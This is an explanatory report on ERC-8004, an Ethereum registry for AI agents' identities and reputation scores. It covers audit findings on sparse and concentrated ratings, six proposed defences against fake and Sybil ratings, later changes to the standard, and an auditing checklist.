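OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, analysed the Ethereum registry up to 9 June 2026. About 95% of agents had no clients on record, and another 4.3% had exactly one. This closely matches the finding by Xiong and colleagues that 4.8% of Ethereum identities had any rating. The match supports the counts, but OB-David did not group raters by funder and so did not test the claim about coordinated raters.

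OB-David also looked at who was rating whom. Ordinary accounts gave most of the ratings, and registered agents rarely rated each other. Agents that were more active on the blockchain tended to have better reputations, but OB-David warns that this may only be because they had more chances to be rated. The correlation therefore gives no reason to think that the scores measure quality.

In the replies, a reader asked whether the agents were inactive or only appeared so because most work happens outside the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was a significant limitation, particularly on Ethereum, where high fees discourage people from recording anything. Other data, such as a platform's own records of completed jobs, could narrow the gap. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little use.

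### Six proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for ERC-8004 and similar registries. The last column of the table shows what each would leave unsolved.

| Recommendation | How it would work | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reserved names from live agents | One standard test checks each agent's link and file, and search tools hide agents that fail | An agent with a correct file may still do no work |
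| Define each tag | The registry sets a unit, a range and a direction for every tag, and reserves one tag for overall ratings | Raters can lie on the correct scale |
| Limit the influence of each rating | The registry uses a median or a trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values), enforces ranges, caps each rater's contribution and gives more weight to scores from many raters with evidence | An attacker can use many addresses |
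| Tie ratings to real dealings | Each rating needs a payment or task record that others can verify, or the registry at least shows how many ratings have one | A principal can hire its own agent |
| Make influence cost more when more is at stake | Raters risk a deposit, or ratings count in proportion to payments | Someone has to settle disputes over deposits |
| Provide a default defence against Sybil identities | The registry groups raters by funder or verified identity, caps each group and stops an owner's whole group from rating its agent | Attackers can use separate funders, and strangers can share one |

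The last recommendation could stop the sixty-rating attack. If the registry counted each funding group as one rater, sixty ratings of 100 from one group would raise the translator's average from 60 to only 61.9. But if the translator's 20 honest clients had all received their first funds from one exchange, they would count as one rater too, and a single false rating of 100 would raise the average to 80. A registry therefore needs a reliable list of exchanges and platforms before it applies this rule automatically.

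Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested these repairs. They suggest that future researchers use the audit data to test them against adaptive attackers and measure how they affect new agents.

### What the designers intended

In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one of its designers wrote that people would always combine ratings, and would filter or weight them by who gave them. The designers never meant a raw average to decide whom to trust. Another participant warned that a single overall score would encourage monopoly. The designers left proof of payment optional because some services are free, some payments are made off the blockchain, and they did not want to tie the standard to one payment system.

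The attack works on clients and websites that average all ratings, but the rating of 690 has no effect on a client that includes only raters it already trusts.

But the importer's agent does not recognise any of the raters. It can get a list of all of another agent's raters from the registry and pass it to the averaging function, but this produces the unfiltered average that the designers warn against. To do better, it needs an outside service that assesses raters, and Xiong and colleagues report that the wider system of rater reputations has not yet appeared. Such services would also have to use the same ratings, most of which have no evidence behind them.

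A 2025 draft of *ERC-8004* limited scores to the range from 0 to 100 and required the rated agent to authorise each rater in advance, but the deployed version has neither rule. Participants in the *ERC-8004* discussion objected that authorisation did not stop fake clients and made honest feedback harder to give. A provider could also have refused to authorise a client that seemed likely to complain. Dropping authorisation was defensible, but dropping the range made the single extreme rating possible.

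### What has changed since the audit

Some services already apply their own filters. Quicknode's explorer, for example, counts only unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 whose main tag is on a list of score-like tags. This removes the 690, but not sixty ratings of 100. Developers are also adding deposits. In the *ERC-8004* discussion, the builder of AgentBond describes a system in which an agent that fails loses money to the client, though the system was running only on a test network.

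Singh reports that by September 2026 the identity and reputation registries were on more than twenty networks, but the standard was still a draft and the validation registry was still missing. Participants in the *ERC-8004* discussion have proposed ways to combine several validators' answers and to label whether a validator repeated the work or only gave an opinion. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports two more drafts in October, on group decisions and on discovery.

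Scores do not carry over from one network to another. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two scores (0.05). *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes giving each agent one identity and one combined score across all networks. Xiong and colleagues advise fixing the separate registries first, because a combined score would spread manipulation from the weakest network to the rest.

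Registration has grown much faster than useful evidence. In early December 2026, ASPERN counted 2.36 million registrations and 912,753 ratings across a wider set of networks. Ten addresses had written 34% of the ratings. Of the 236,855 rated agents, 92% had only one rater. For these agents, the choice between a mean and a median hardly matters because both reflect one rater's opinion.

### A checklist for any registry

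An auditor can apply the same tests elsewhere, with a few additions:

1. **Working agents.** Fetch every description file and send a request to every listed service. Publish the share that answers, not just the number of registrations.
2. **Common scales.** Check that every tag has a stated unit, range and direction, and that no score mixes different tags.
3. **Resistance.** Calculate how many false ratings would move a typical agent above or below the score that clients require. Test attacks in both directions.
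4. **Evidence.** Match ratings to payments or completed tasks in an independent record. Do not rely on what the rater's own report claims.
5. **Cost.** Compare the price of the cheapest successful attack with the largest job that the false score could win.
6. **Independence.** Group raters by source of funds, timing and repeated values. Identify exchanges and platforms first, and examine a sample of the groups by hand.
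7. **What remains.** Recalculate scores without the suspicious ratings. Report how many agents still have a score, and how many independent raters it comes from.
8. **Prediction.** Give agents with high and low scores the same new tasks, have someone check the work, and see whether the high scorers do better. Xiong and colleagues' audit did not include this test, and a registry could pass all the others and still fail it.
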